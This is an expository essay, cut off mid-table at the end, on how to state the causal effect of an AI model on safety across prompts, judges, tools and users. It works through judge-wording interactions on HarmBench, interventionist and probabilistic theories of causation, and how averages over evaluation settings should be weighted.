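# Stating the causal effect of an AI model on safety when prompts, tools and users vary

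## What it means to say that a model has an effect on safety

Developers, government institutes and independent researchers publish the results of their safety tests on AI models in system cards, benchmark papers and audit reports. Many of these reports contain some version of the sentence "model A is safer than model B". Readers usually take it as a causal claim that replacing model B with model A would reduce harm. Whether the test results support that claim depends on several choices that the sentence leaves out.

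"Safer" can refer to the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, how readily it agrees with a user's false beliefs, or how many harmless questions it refuses. It can also refer to a typical answer or to the worst answer in a thousand. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose, using mean scores for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. The meaning of "safer" also depends on the comparison. Model B might be a competitor's product or last year's version, and a reader who worries about misuse may want to compare model A with no AI model at all. It also matters who uses the model, and whether it runs in a plain chat window or inside a program that can browse the web and execute code. A beginner who asks once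 and an expert who asks fifty times may get very different results from the same model.

### The parts of a safety evaluation

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a pattern that many safety tests of language models follow. The evaluator sends potentially harmful requests to a model. A second language model, the judge, labels each response harmful or not harmful, and the evaluator reports the percentage labelled harmful as the main result. Zhang used HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 such requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and copyright.

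The requests are the items of the test. The evaluator puts a prompt around each item, which includes any instructions and an answer format such as multiple choice or free text. Inference settings control how random the model's output is and how long the model reasons before it answers. Some tests run the model inside a scaffold (also called a "harness"), which is software that splits a task into parts, calls tools such as a search engine, and passes text from one model call to the next. The judge can be a person, a simple program or another model. When people take part, their skill and persistence also affect the result. The term *evaluation setting* covers everything in a test other than the model that can change the result: prompt, answer format, scaffold, tools, user and judge.

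Evaluators have to decide what counts as part of the model and what counts as part of the setting. The International Network tells them to document whether the developer's safeguards were on or off, and which company served the model, because different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If "model A" refused more requests, a reader needs to know whether the refusals came from the trained model or from a filter in front of it.

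Most reports then pool the labels, averaging them over all items and often over several benchmarks. Evaluators can learn very little from one harmful response to one request, and a large, varied set of items makes it less likely that quirks in a few questions decide the result. Limited resources are another reason. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations that lack time, expertise or resources. People who choose between models also want a number they can compare. The International Network accepts averages for headline comparisons but considers them insufficient on their own, and asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and judge decisions.

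### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing what happens under one condition with what would have happened under another. They call the two results potential outcomes, and the two conditions form the contrast. In the section *Problem of causal inference*, Van Buuren's textbook gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives four more years after the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new surgery. The surgery's effect on Joyce is a loss of three years. No doctor can observe this effect, because she receives only one of the treatments.

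For AI models, let Y(m, s) be the outcome when model m runs in setting s. If the outcome is harm, Y equals 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so the useful quantity is the expected value E[Y(m, s)], the mean over many runs. The setting-specific effect of using model a instead of model b is

E[Y(a, s)] − E[Y(b, s)].

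*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of difference, E[Y(a) − Y(a′)], for any choice a developer makes, whether of model, prompt or training data. A setting can be narrow, such as one request with one judge, or broad, such as all 400 HarmBench requests with one judge. In the broad case, E also averages over the requests.

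Zhang collected one response per request from each of six models and had a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, label every response under twelve differently worded judge prompts. As an example, the table gives the percentage of responses labelled harmful for three of the models and two of the wordings.

| Instruction to the judge | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1: check each claim in the response separately | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
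| Wording 2: give one overall verdict | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 |

The effect of using GLM-5 instead of Claude Sonnet is +3.5 percentage points (pp) of harm under wording 1 and −1.8 pp under wording 2. Both wordings contain the same definition of harm, and the judge read the same responses each time. Statisticians call it an interaction when the size or sign of a model's effect changes from one setting to another. The interaction is milder for DeepSeek V3, which has 8.5 pp more harm than Claude Sonnet under wording 1 and 12.2 pp more under wording 2, so only the size of the effect changes.

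An average effect combines the effects in each setting using stated weights. With equal weights on the two wordings, GLM-5 is 0.85 pp above Claude Sonnet, which is not the correct figure for either wording. The weights should come from the target distribution, the mix of settings to which the claim applies. Some philosophers of causation require more than an average effect. Under their requirement, called contextual unanimity, a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context. Choosing GLM-5 over Claude Sonnet would not meet that requirement here.

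The interaction between a model and its conditions can be so strong that little of the effect is due to the model alone. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) gives a ratio for this in tests of which outcomes a model prefers. The numerator measures how much a model's ordering of the outcomes changes with the measurement method. The denominator is the numerator plus the part of the ordering that all the methods share. When the ratio is near one, a result describes the model and method together and should not be attributed to the model alone.

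### Interventions, estimands, confounders and mediators

The notation assumes that someone can swap the models and leave everything else unchanged. An intervention is a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. Changing the model's name in the test software comes close to this. If the evaluator also gives the new model a longer prompt, the result no longer isolates the model's effect. The course notes *Causes* quote the statistician Paul Holland, who held that something counts as a cause only if an experimenter could in principle assign it as a treatment, and that attributes are not causes. By that standard, the company's deployment of model A can be a cause of reduced harm, but model A's safety cannot, because it is an attribute.

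The estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state it without reference to any statistical model. Andrew Heiss applies their advice in *Theoretical and empirical estimands* and says the statement needs a hypothetical intervention, a quantity for each unit, and a target population. For a bank choosing a chatbot, the intervention might be replacing model B with model A, the unit quantity might be the difference in harm on a single customer request, and the population might be all requests that customers send in a year. The difference between the models' HarmBench scores could be used to estimate this effect, but the estimate would probably be poor because few bank customers send requests like those in HarmBench.

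A confounder influences both the choice of model and the outcome, which makes a plain comparison misleading. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that directs each user query to one of several models. If the router sends hard queries to the larger model, that model may do worse in the logs even if it would do better on any given query. Users can cause the same distortion without a router, because the factors that lead people to one model can also influence how they judge its output (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026, *The Partial Testimony of Logs*). For example, if specialists favour model A and mark its answers strictly, its average score falls because of its users. A small randomised experiment that overrides the users' choice of model removes this bias.

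A mediator is something the model influences and through which it affects the outcome. Suppose model A searches the web more often than model B and sometimes copies dangerous details from the pages it finds. An evaluator who compares only runs with equal numbers of searches will miss part of the harm that model A causes. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, list tool use as an example of mediation and warn against controlling for the mediator when estimating the total effect. A data file may record query difficulty in the same way as the number of searches, but adjusting for difficulty corrects a comparison, and adjusting for searches can distort it.

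### Swapping models, giving access, changing the setting

Three kinds of causal claim appear in safety reports, often in the same paragraph and in the same words.

A claim about swapping models compares E[Y(a, s)] with E[Y(b, s)]. This comparison is useful to a company that has already decided to deploy a model and is choosing which one.

A claim about access compares people who can use a model with people who cannot. Most worries about misuse take this form, such as whether a chatbot makes it easier for a novice to produce a weapon. Evaluators call tests of these claims human uplift studies, and the International Network describes their baseline as a "status quo" such as an internet search. The unit is now a person. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with access and Y(0) is their outcome without it, the usual estimand is the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], which *Statistical Foundations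 of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) defines for randomised experiments with two groups. Joyce's problem applies here too, because someone who has completed a task with the model's help cannot then attempt it afresh without that help. Researchers therefore assign people to groups at random and compare the group averages.

Benchmark scores do not establish how access to a model changes risk. Model A may answer a larger number of dangerous questions than model B and still add nothing to what people could already do, because a search engine gives them the same facts or because they do not know what to ask. Two models with identical scores may also both raise the risk well above its level with internet search alone.

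A claim about the effect of the setting compares the same model in two settings, E[Y(m, s′)] − E[Y(m, s)]. In the table above, changing wording 1 to wording 2 raises Claude Sonnet's harmful-response rate by 12.0 pp, although its responses were identical. Other features of a test have effects of similar size. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 pp on otherwise identical items. A setting can also change what the model does, for example when a scaffold drops a warning from the prompt before the model receives it. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the behaviour changed or only its measurement.

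The danger of mixing these claims is greatest when somebody puts results from different teams side by side. Imagine that one laboratory reports 13.3% for DeepSeek V3 with wording 1 and another reports 16.8% for Claude Sonnet with wording 2. DeepSeek V3 appears safer by 3.5 pp. The difference breaks down as follows:

13.3 − 16.8 = (13.3 − 4.8) + (4.8 − 16.8) = 8.5 − 12.0 = −3.5.

The 8.5 is the effect of using DeepSeek V3 instead of Claude Sonnet with wording 1, and DeepSeek V3 does worse. The 12.0 comes entirely from the judge's instructions and is large enough to hide that effect. In Zhang's full results, DeepSeek V3 has the higher harmful-response rate under all twelve wordings.

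### Running both models on the same items

Running both models on the same items in the same setting fixes that error and also removes confounding by the choice of model. The evaluator sends every item to both models, so no user or router chooses between them and neither gets harder requests than the other. Joyce's doctors cannot do this. The design is also efficient, because comparisons within items cancel the noise that the models share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends confidence intervals on the differences between models for this reason.

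What the design secures is internal validity, which *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains as the question whether an estimate reflects a genuine causal effect. External validity is a separate matter: whether the effect applies to the case that the reader cares about. The gap is visible in the formula that *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives for two models that receive the same inputs. In slightly shortened form it reads

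Δ = E[ℓ(X, Y\*, Y₁) − ℓ(X, Y\*, Y₂)], with (X, Y\*) drawn from D.

Here X is an input, Y\* is the reference answer, Y₁ and Y₂ are the two models' outputs, ℓ is the scoring rule, and D is the distribution of inputs. Sending each X to both models makes the subtraction fair, but someone still has to choose D, and a different choice can change Δ for the same two models.

Even on a fixed benchmark, a model's accuracy can mean two things. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized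 accuracy. Both measures cover only questions like those in the test, so neither extends to another scaffold or another group of users.

Drawing conclusions beyond the test items requires assumptions, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls generalization conditions. One is that the evaluation data are independent of the models. If model A's developer trained it on the benchmark, its lead may disappear on new requests, however carefully the evaluator matched the runs.

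Using the same setting for both models may not treat them equally, either. A prompt that works well for model A may work badly for model B, so the International Network wants scoring always to be the same but lets the goal determine how strictly prompts must match. Comparing both models with the same prompt and comparing each model with its best prompt are different estimands. A shared judge can also favour one model. Frauen and colleagues discuss a judge that prefers long responses. Without unbiased human labels to check it against, more judged examples give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. They also list self-enhancement among the known biases of model judges, which calls for some caution about the Claude Sonnet column in the table, where the judge was scoring its own answers.

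## Must an effect hold in every setting, or only on average?

Changing the model can raise the rate of harmful responses in one setting and lower it in another, as happened with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet when the judge's instructions changed. Someone who says a model "causes more harm" might mean that it does so in every setting, in most of them, or on balance. Philosophers of causation argued about this ambiguity through the 1980s, with smoking and lung cancer as their usual example. Their arguments are easier to follow alongside a later definition of cause from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003).

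### What counts as an intervention

Woodward starts from the idea that people can, at least in principle, use a cause to change its effect, so he has to say which changes to the cause count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Changes in air pressure move the dial and bring storms. If an experimenter looks up the air pressure before setting the dial by hand, the dial may still predict storms without influencing them. A drug trial can mislead in a similar way, because patients who take an ineffective drug may recover through the placebo effect of being treated.

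Woodward excludes such cases with four conditions. Let I be the intervention, X the variable it changes, and Y the outcome.

1. I alone sets the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. The placebo effect breaks this condition.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. Air pressure breaks this condition when it guides the experimenter's hand.
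4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

In a safety test, X is the choice of model and Y is harm. An evaluator who changes the model's name in the test script usually meets all four conditions, but each can fail. A router may override the script and choose which model answers. The new model may come from a different provider, whose content filter affects harm separately from the model. An evaluator who has read the requests may give the difficult ones to model A. The judge may be updated between the two runs. The definition doesn't require a person to make the change, so an outage that happens to move users from one model to another could also qualify as an intervention.

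Critics have called such accounts circular, because they explain causation through interventions, which are themselves explained through causation. Woodward does not claim to reduce causation to anything simpler, but he argues that a researcher can check the four conditions for an intervention without already knowing whether X causes Y.

If other causes of Y change the size of X's effect on Y, the researcher has to state the effect for a particular background context. For an AI model, that context is the evaluation setting, and the effect stated for it is the setting-specific effect.

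### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward uses the word "cause" for several relations, which differ in what the investigator holds fixed.

X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X changes Y. The investigator doesn't hold fixed anything that X influences, so the intervention can affect Y through any intermediate variable.

*The Logical Form of Interventionism*, by Baumgartner, quotes a definition of *direct cause* from Woodward's book. For X to be a direct cause of Y relative to a chosen set of variables, there must be a possible intervention on X that changes Y, or the probability of Y, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed at some value. Separate interventions hold those variables fixed, so X no longer affects them.

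X is a *contributing cause* of Y along a particular route if X influences Y through the variables on that route. The investigator fixes the variables off the route and lets those on it respond.

One of these relations can hold without another when X raises Y through one path and lowers it through another. Suppose that model A differs from model B only in how often it refuses and how often it searches the web. Model A refuses more often, which lowers harm by 6 percentage points when the number of searches is held fixed. It also runs three more searches per task, and each search raises harm by 2 percentage points, so the two effects cancel.

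| Claim about model A against model B | What the evaluator fixes besides prompt, tools on offer, user and judge | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total cause | Nothing | −6 + 3 × 2 = 0 pp |
| Direct cause, with only model, searches and harm in the set | Number of searches | −6 pp |
| Contributing cause through search | Refusals | +6 pp |

Choosing model A affects harm by two routes, but it is not a total cause of harm here. Its direct effect also depends on which variables the evaluator includes. If the evaluator adds refusals and holds them fixed along with the searches, no difference between the models remains, so the choice of model is no longer a direct cause.

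Fixing a variable is sometimes impractical. An evaluator can equalise the searches by giving both models the same stored pages, but cannot equalise refusals this way, because a refusal is part of the model's output. Comparing only the requests that both models answered is not an intervention on refusals, because those requests may differ from the rest. On Baumgartner's reading of the 2003 book, a claim of direct causation is false if nobody could hold the other variables fixed. Woodward instead treated such claims as ill-defined in a 2008 paper. Either way, an author who calls a model more dangerous "apart from its refusals" should describe an experiment that could test the statement. The total effect avoids this problem because measuring it does not require holding refusals fixed.

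Philosophy's standard example of opposing routes comes from Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis through their effect on the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a significant risk factor. For many women the pills lower the overall risk. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, calls the overall result the net effect and the result along one route a component effect, and argues that neither is more entitled to be called "causation". He imagines Carla, who is likely to become pregnant and avoids the pill for fear of thrombosis. She has made a mistake, because the net effect should guide her choice. A manufacturer designing a safer pill, however, needs the component effect on the blood. Similarly, a company choosing between models A and B needs the net effect, while a developer improving model A needs to know about the searches.

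All these definitions require only that *some* intervention changes the outcome, whereas earlier theories of causation required much more. So choosing model A over model B counts as a cause of harm if it changes the rate of harm in even one setting, whether it raises or lowers that rate and whatever it does in other settings.

### A rise in every context

One event can raise the probability of another without causing it. This is a problem for the simple form of the earlier theories, which defined a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. In *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025), Weinberger gives the example of a strong Belgian beer that makes him happy tonight and gives him a headache tomorrow. His happiness raises the probability of a headache but doesn't cause it. Among evenings when he drinks the beer, being happy doesn't make a headache more likely.

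Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, takes a similar example from a letter she received from TIAA-CREF, an insurance company for college teachers. Its policyholders are likely to live long, but buying a policy is not a way to live longer. Cartwright argued that statistical associations cannot distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones, so science also needs causal laws.

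To connect those laws with probabilities, she proposed a test. List all the other causes of the effect E, including factors that prevent it. Leave out the candidate cause C and anything that C itself brings about on the way to E. Each combination of values of the remaining factors is a background context, K. Then C causes E if and only if

P(E | C and K) > P(E | not-C and K) for every K.

In the beer example, K includes whether Weinberger drank the beer, and within each K happiness makes no difference to the headache.

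The test has two requirements. The first is that each context be homogeneous, so that nothing else relevant varies within it. *Probabilities and Causes* (Papineau, 1985) illustrates this with patients whose recovery depends on both penicillin and age. Dividing them by penicillin alone leaves old and young patients mixed together, so the researcher must also divide them by age. The division is homogeneous when no further split would change the proportion who recover. The second requirement, expressed by the words "for every K", is contextual unanimity, meaning that the effect must hold in every context.

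Unanimity requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every context. Striking a match without oxygen does not light it, so under this requirement striking matches does not cause them to light. Cartwright responded by proposing a separate causal law for each combination of causes, with one law for striking in oxygen and another for striking without it. In 1980, Brian Skyrms proposed the weaker rule that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in some contexts and lower it in none. Striking a match counts as a cause under this rule, because it raises the probability of lighting when there is oxygen and makes no difference when there is none.

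Ellery Eells kept the strict requirement of unanimity, that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every context, but applied it within a stated population. For example, striking is a positive cause of lighting in the population of matches in oxygen. If a factor raises the probability of an effect in some of a population's contexts and lowers it in others, Eells calls it a mixed cause in that population. Weinberger objects that whenever unanimity fails, Eells can divide the population until it holds.

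### The rare gene and the fair sample

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* summarises a counterexample that John Dupré put forward in 1984. If a very rare gene made its carriers less likely to develop lung cancer when they smoked, smoking would lower the probability of cancer in one background context. Smoking would then fail both Cartwright's test and Skyrms's weaker rule. Yet few people who learned about the gene would stop saying that smoking causes lung cancer.

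The problem arises even if nobody finds the gene. Dupré (1990) points out in *Probabilistic Causality* that researchers have no evidence ruling out such a minority and probably could never get any. If causation required unanimity, nobody would have good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer.

Dupré proposed that a cause should raise the probability of its effect in a fair sample, one in which the relevant background factors are as common as they are in the population. This amounts to averaging the effect over contexts, weighting each by its share of the population. He also criticised Cartwright and Eells for holding independent causes fixed while letting intermediate variables respond. He wanted to average over both. In Woodward's terms, Dupré's concept is close to a total effect averaged over a population.

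The table applies the three rules to invented patterns. The numbers are changes in the probability of the effect, in percentage points.

| Effects within the population | Rise in every context (Cartwright) | Rise in some, fall in none (Skyrms) | Rise in a fair sample (Dupré) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 for everyone | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| +50 for one person in ten, 0 for the rest | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
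| +10 for nearly everyone, −1 for carriers of a rare gene | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| +30 for a quarter, −10 for the rest | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

### Eells's reply and Dupré's rejoinder

Eells defended unanimity in *Probabilistic Causality* (1987). His main reply to Dupré's rare-gene example was that a causal claim relates a cause, an effect and a population, and that Dupré had left out the population. On this view, smoking prevents cancer among carriers of the gene, causes it among everyone else, and is a mixed cause in the two groups together.

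Eells also attacked the fair sample. Suppose that smoking makes heart attacks less likely among people who exercise and more likely among people who do not. Whether smoking "causes" heart attacks on average then depends on how many people exercise. If smoking lowered the risk by 2 percentage points for exercisers and raised it by 4 for everyone else, it would be harmful on average in a population where half exercise and protective where 80% do. Eells found this unacceptable, because smoking would change from a cause to a preventive while its effect on each kind of person stayed the same. He called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" and thought that Dupré's proposal belonged, if anywhere, to the method of finding causes, not to an account of what causes are.

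Dupré accepted the result about exercise but denied that it was a problem. If human biochemistry had been different, smoking might have protected people from heart disease, and he saw no reason why people's habits should matter less than their biochemistry. Learning that smoking protects some subgroup adds to the claim about the whole population but doesn't refute it. He agreed with Eells that causal claims need a population, but he wanted one that researchers could identify in advance, such as the people of a country. Unanimity would require researchers to discover every relevant factor before they knew which population their claim was about.

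Dupré also pointed out that n relevant factors, each present or absent, give 2ⁿ contexts. He thought that as many as 31 factors might well affect the probability of a heart attack, which would give more than two billion contexts. That number is of the same order as the human population, so the average context would contain about one person and many would be empty. Nobody could check whether smoking was harmful in all of them. Eells might reply that only contexts with somebody in them matter, but Dupré answered that the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could then make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

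His argument from experiments is perhaps the most damaging. Researchers usually regard a controlled experiment as the best evidence of a causal relation. If they assign people at random to smoke or not to smoke and find more cancer among the smokers, they have measured an average effect. Under the unanimity requirement, they have learned only that smoking does not prevent cancer throughout the population, and that it causes cancer in some population they cannot identify.

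Cartwright's later work contains a partial defence. The course notes *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's* *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* quote her as saying that some methods work without full knowledge of the other causes, although their justification rests on a formula that holds all of those causes fixed. This answers the complaint that researchers would need to know everything before starting. It does not settle the question of unanimity, because a successful experiment does not show whether some people respond in the opposite way.

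These arguments stem from a disagreement about what the world is like. Eells's theory assumes that a complete list of factors exists and that, once all of them are fixed, the cause affects the outcome in only one direction. Dupré saw no reason to believe in a finest level of description and called the assumption covert determinism. He thought a theory of causation should assume only what is needed to explain how experiments can reveal causes.

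Hitchcock considers the dispute misguided, because Dupré and Eells agree about all the facts of the example. They define different concepts, and each has its uses. A government that wants to know whether a higher tobacco tax will reduce lung cancer needs the average effect, provided the tax applies to everyone alike and the harm of smoking does not depend on how many people smoke. Eells wanted law-like causal claims that stay true when the make-up of the population changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a similar conclusion and adds that Eells's vocabulary is more informative, because it describes smoking as a mixed cause overall, positive without the gene and negative with it, rather than simply as a cause.

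Dupré's rejoinder makes a strong case that an effect need not hold in every setting to count as causal, but a weaker case against reporting whether it does. Someone who knows the result of their genetic test would be poorly served by advice based on the population average, however fair the sample.

### Weinberger's argument from causal graphs

Weinberger thinks the participants worried about unanimity because they lacked a proper theory of confounding. His account uses causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another represents a direct causal relationship. Suppose income affects both exercise and heart disease, and so confounds the effect of exercise on heart disease. Comparing people with the same income blocks the path through income and leaves the effect of exercise. Researchers who know the graph can work out which variables to hold fixed to remove the bias, often far fewer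 than all the causes of the outcome.

Holding more variables fixed can introduce bias. In Weinberger's example, a restaurant may be popular for its food or its view. Among popular restaurants, those with poor views tend to have good food, because something else must explain their popularity. A researcher who studied only popular restaurants could therefore wrongly conclude that a good view makes the food worse. A researcher who controls for everything would make the same mistake, but Cartwright's test avoids it because popularity is not a cause of good food and so does not enter K.

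Confounding is therefore a different problem from variation in the effect. In another of Weinberger's examples, which has no confounding, exercise reduces the risk of heart disease by 20 points for people with a family history of the disease and by 10 points for others. If a quarter of the population has this history, the average reduction is 12.5 points. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of that average even if nobody records family history.

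According to Weinberger, earlier writers regularly confused the two problems. He cites a passage in which Eells defends unanimity as a way to control for spurious correlations. The concern was reasonable at the time, because a correlation may vanish when researchers divide the population by one more variable, and without a general theory they could not tell when it was safe to stop dividing. They could be sure only if they divided by every cause of the outcome. With a causal graph, researchers can establish that they have removed the confounding, and dividing further will then not show that the effect is spurious. Weinberger concludes that average effects are legitimate causal quantities, and that an account of causation does not have to say whether causes raise or lower the probability of their effects.

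Weinberger argues convincingly against Eells that unanimity is neither necessary for removing bias nor a good way to remove it. This gives Dupré only limited support, because Weinberger also finds the notion of a fair sample unhelpful and notes that Dupré offered no account of confounding either.

The argument is less useful to someone who has removed the bias and must decide what to publish. An average of 12.5 points is correct only for a population in which a quarter of people have a family history. Weinberger's example assumes a sample that is random with respect to family history, but whoever chooses the sample also chooses the population to which the average applies. A reader in a different population needs separate figures for people with and without a family history.

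An average effect can also be zero when the effect in every group is not. If exercise instead raised the risk by 30 points in the quarter of people with a family history and lowered it by 10 points in everyone else, the average effect would be zero. Weinberger accepts that researchers should report a zero average effect in such a case, and that this is compatible with an arrow from exercise to heart disease in the graph. But "no effect on average" would be poor advice for everyone in that population. Researchers can use the graph to estimate the average effect and, with data on family history, the effect in each group, but the graph contains no rule for choosing between them. Weinberger remarks that effects in subpopulations are often useful to measure, and when to report them depends on who will use the result.

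### Stability as a matter of degree

Woodward describes how causal relations vary across contexts without making uniformity a condition of causation. A causal relation is more *stable* the wider the range of background conditions in which it holds. Striking a match lights it in most kitchens, at most temperatures and for most brands, but not in a vacuum. In Dupré's example, smoking fails the test of unanimity because of a few people with an unusual gene, but its relation to cancer is still highly stable.

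Weinberger connects this idea with Woodward's view that invariance comes in degrees. He distinguishes invariance under interventions on the cause from invariance under changes in the background, and holds that only the first makes a relation causal. An effect that occurs in one narrow context is therefore as causal as one that occurs everywhere, but its low stability limits where anyone can rely on it.

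Stability also differs from the average. An effect of +5 points for everyone has the same average as an effect of +50 points for one person in ten, but it is much more stable (see the first two rows of the table of invented patterns). Both patterns count as causes under Skyrms's rule and the fair sample. Cartwright's rule separates them but puts the second in the same category as a complete reversal. A graded description can distinguish all three patterns.

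The degree of stability is hard to state because it depends on what one counts. Smoking causes cancer in one of two contexts if the contexts are "has the gene" and "lacks the gene", but it causes cancer in nearly all people. Researchers who count people are using the same weights as the fair sample. Researchers must also decide whether only the sign of the effect has to stay the same or its size too, since an effect can keep its sign in every context while its size varies tenfold. Dupré noticed that Eells treated a factor that reverses an effect very differently from one that merely weakens it, and thought the distinction arbitrary. The sign may be enough to choose between two options, but a forecast of how many people will fall ill also needs the size.

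An author who knows only a model's average effect should call it an average and name the mix of settings, because many readers will assume that an unqualified "model A is safer" covers their own case. If the effect had the same sign in every tested setting, the author can say so and list what varied. Zhang could say this of DeepSeek V3 compared with Claude Sonnet, adding that only the judge's wording varied. For GLM-5, a report should give the reversal alongside the average. Authors should also state whether they let refusals and tool use change with the model or held either one fixed.

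## Which settings to fix, which to average over, and with what weights

An author who reports an average effect has to decide which settings go into it and how much each one counts. In the notation of potential outcomes, the average effect of using model a instead of model b is

Σ w(s) · (E[Y(a, s)] − E[Y(b, s)]).

The sum runs over the settings s, and the weights w(s) are zero or positive and add up to one. Fixing part of a test is a special case. For example, an evaluator who runs both models only in a plain chat window gives that setting a weight of one and all others a weight of zero.

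A feature of the setting belongs in the average if it will vary in the use the claim describes. A bank that will never switch on web search can run every test without it, but its customers phrase their questions in thousands of ways, so the test has to cover many phrasings. The judge, by contrast, exists only in the test, so records of customers' behaviour can't supply weights for it. An evaluator can defend the choice of judge by checking the judge's labels against careful human ones, or report results for several judges.

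### Where the weights come from

Suppose that an evaluator measures how often two models respond harmfully in three settings.

| Setting | Model A | Model B | Effect of using A instead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 3% | 7% | −4 pp |
| Web search | 9% | 10% | −1 pp |
| Writing and running code | 12% | 6% | +6 pp |

Correct calculations can disagree about which model causes more harm, depending on how chat, search and coding are weighted. With equal weights, model A causes 0.3 pp more harm than model B. On a benchmark that takes 70% of its items from chat, 20% from search and 10% from coding, model A would cause 2.4 pp less harm. For a software company, which might expect 30% chat, 20% search and 50% coding, model A causes 1.6 pp more harm. With all the weight on coding, it causes 6 pp more.

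The result of equal weighting depends on how the evaluator divides up the settings. If she splits chat into English and other languages, and the effect is −4 pp in both, chat now has half the total weight. The average moves from +0.3 pp to about −0.8 pp, although the models behave as before. A benchmark's own mix has a similar weakness, since it reflects the items its creators were able to collect, but another laboratory can use exactly the same mix.

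Weights based on expected deployment are suited to forecasting. If the software company handles a million requests a year, an average effect of 1.6 pp means 16,000 more harmful responses. The company needs usage data to set these weights, and the most dangerous uses may be so rare that they hardly affect the result. When some harmful responses do much more damage than others, the evaluator can score the damage in Y instead of recording only yes or no, and still base the weights on how often each setting occurs.

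Putting all the weight on the worst setting makes sense for deliberate misuse, because an attacker chooses the setting. But "worst" could mean the setting where model A compares worst with model B, or the setting where each model has its highest rate of harmful responses. Model A compares worst in coding, where its rate is 6 pp higher. An attacker seeking the highest rate would choose coding if they had model A (12%) and web search if they had model B (10%). The difference between those rates is 2 pp, and it is not a weighted average of the effects in the table, because it compares the models in different settings.

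### Weights that nobody chose

Researchers who work from logs often estimate a model's effect with a linear regression of the outcome on the choice of model and the features of the setting. Poirier and Słoczyński (2024), in *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands*, examine which average such a regression produces. Let p(s) be the share of runs in setting s that use model A, and let τ(s) be the effect of model A in that setting. Assume that, within a setting, the choice of model is unrelated to how the run would turn out under either model. If the regression also has a separate indicator for each setting, its coefficient for model A is

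β = E[p(s)(1 − p(s)) · τ(s)] / E[p(s)(1 − p(s))].

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two models each handle half the runs in a setting, and it approaches zero when one model handles nearly all of them. The regression therefore gives extra weight to settings where the runs are split more evenly, whether or not those settings matter most to the reader.

For example, suppose half the runs in a log have tools. Model A handles 50% of the runs without tools and 90% of those with them. It lowers harm by 2 pp without tools and raises it by 6 pp with them, so its average effect over the whole log is +2 pp. The regression factors are 0.25 and 0.09, which put 74% of the weight on runs without tools. The coefficient is therefore +0.1 pp, and a reader would probably conclude that the models are equally safe.

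Poirier and Słoczyński also calculate the largest share of the population for which such a coefficient is guaranteed to equal the average effect. In this example it is 68% of the log, made up of all the runs without tools and a little over a third of the runs with them. If model A handles only 10% of all runs, and some settings divide their runs evenly between the models, this share is at most 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36%. The coefficient equals the average effect over the whole population only if p(1 − p) is uncorrelated with the effect. An experiment that assigns model A with the same probability in every setting meets this condition.

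Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating the effect in each setting and then applying weights, which should fit the decision at hand. A decision about withdrawing model A needs weights from the runs it handles now, 64% of which have tools. Its average effect in those runs is +3.1 pp, so replacing it with model B would reduce harm. The weights must change if the decision is whether to extend model A to the runs that model B handles now, because only one in six of those has tools. Model A's average effect there is −0.7 pp, so extending it would also reduce harm.

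Some other estimation methods can give settings negative weights, so model A might be estimated to raise harm even though it lowers harm in every setting. Poirier and Słoczyński cite a result showing that this cannot happen when none of the weights are negative.

### Pooled scores that reverse the answer

Regression at least compares the models within settings. Pooling all the runs does not, and can rank the models in the wrong order. This could happen, for example, in an evaluation where some runs had tools and others did not.

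| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs without tools | 95% | 90% |
| Safe runs with tools | 75% | 70% |
| Share of runs with tools | 80% | 20% |
| Safe runs, pooled | 79% | 86% |

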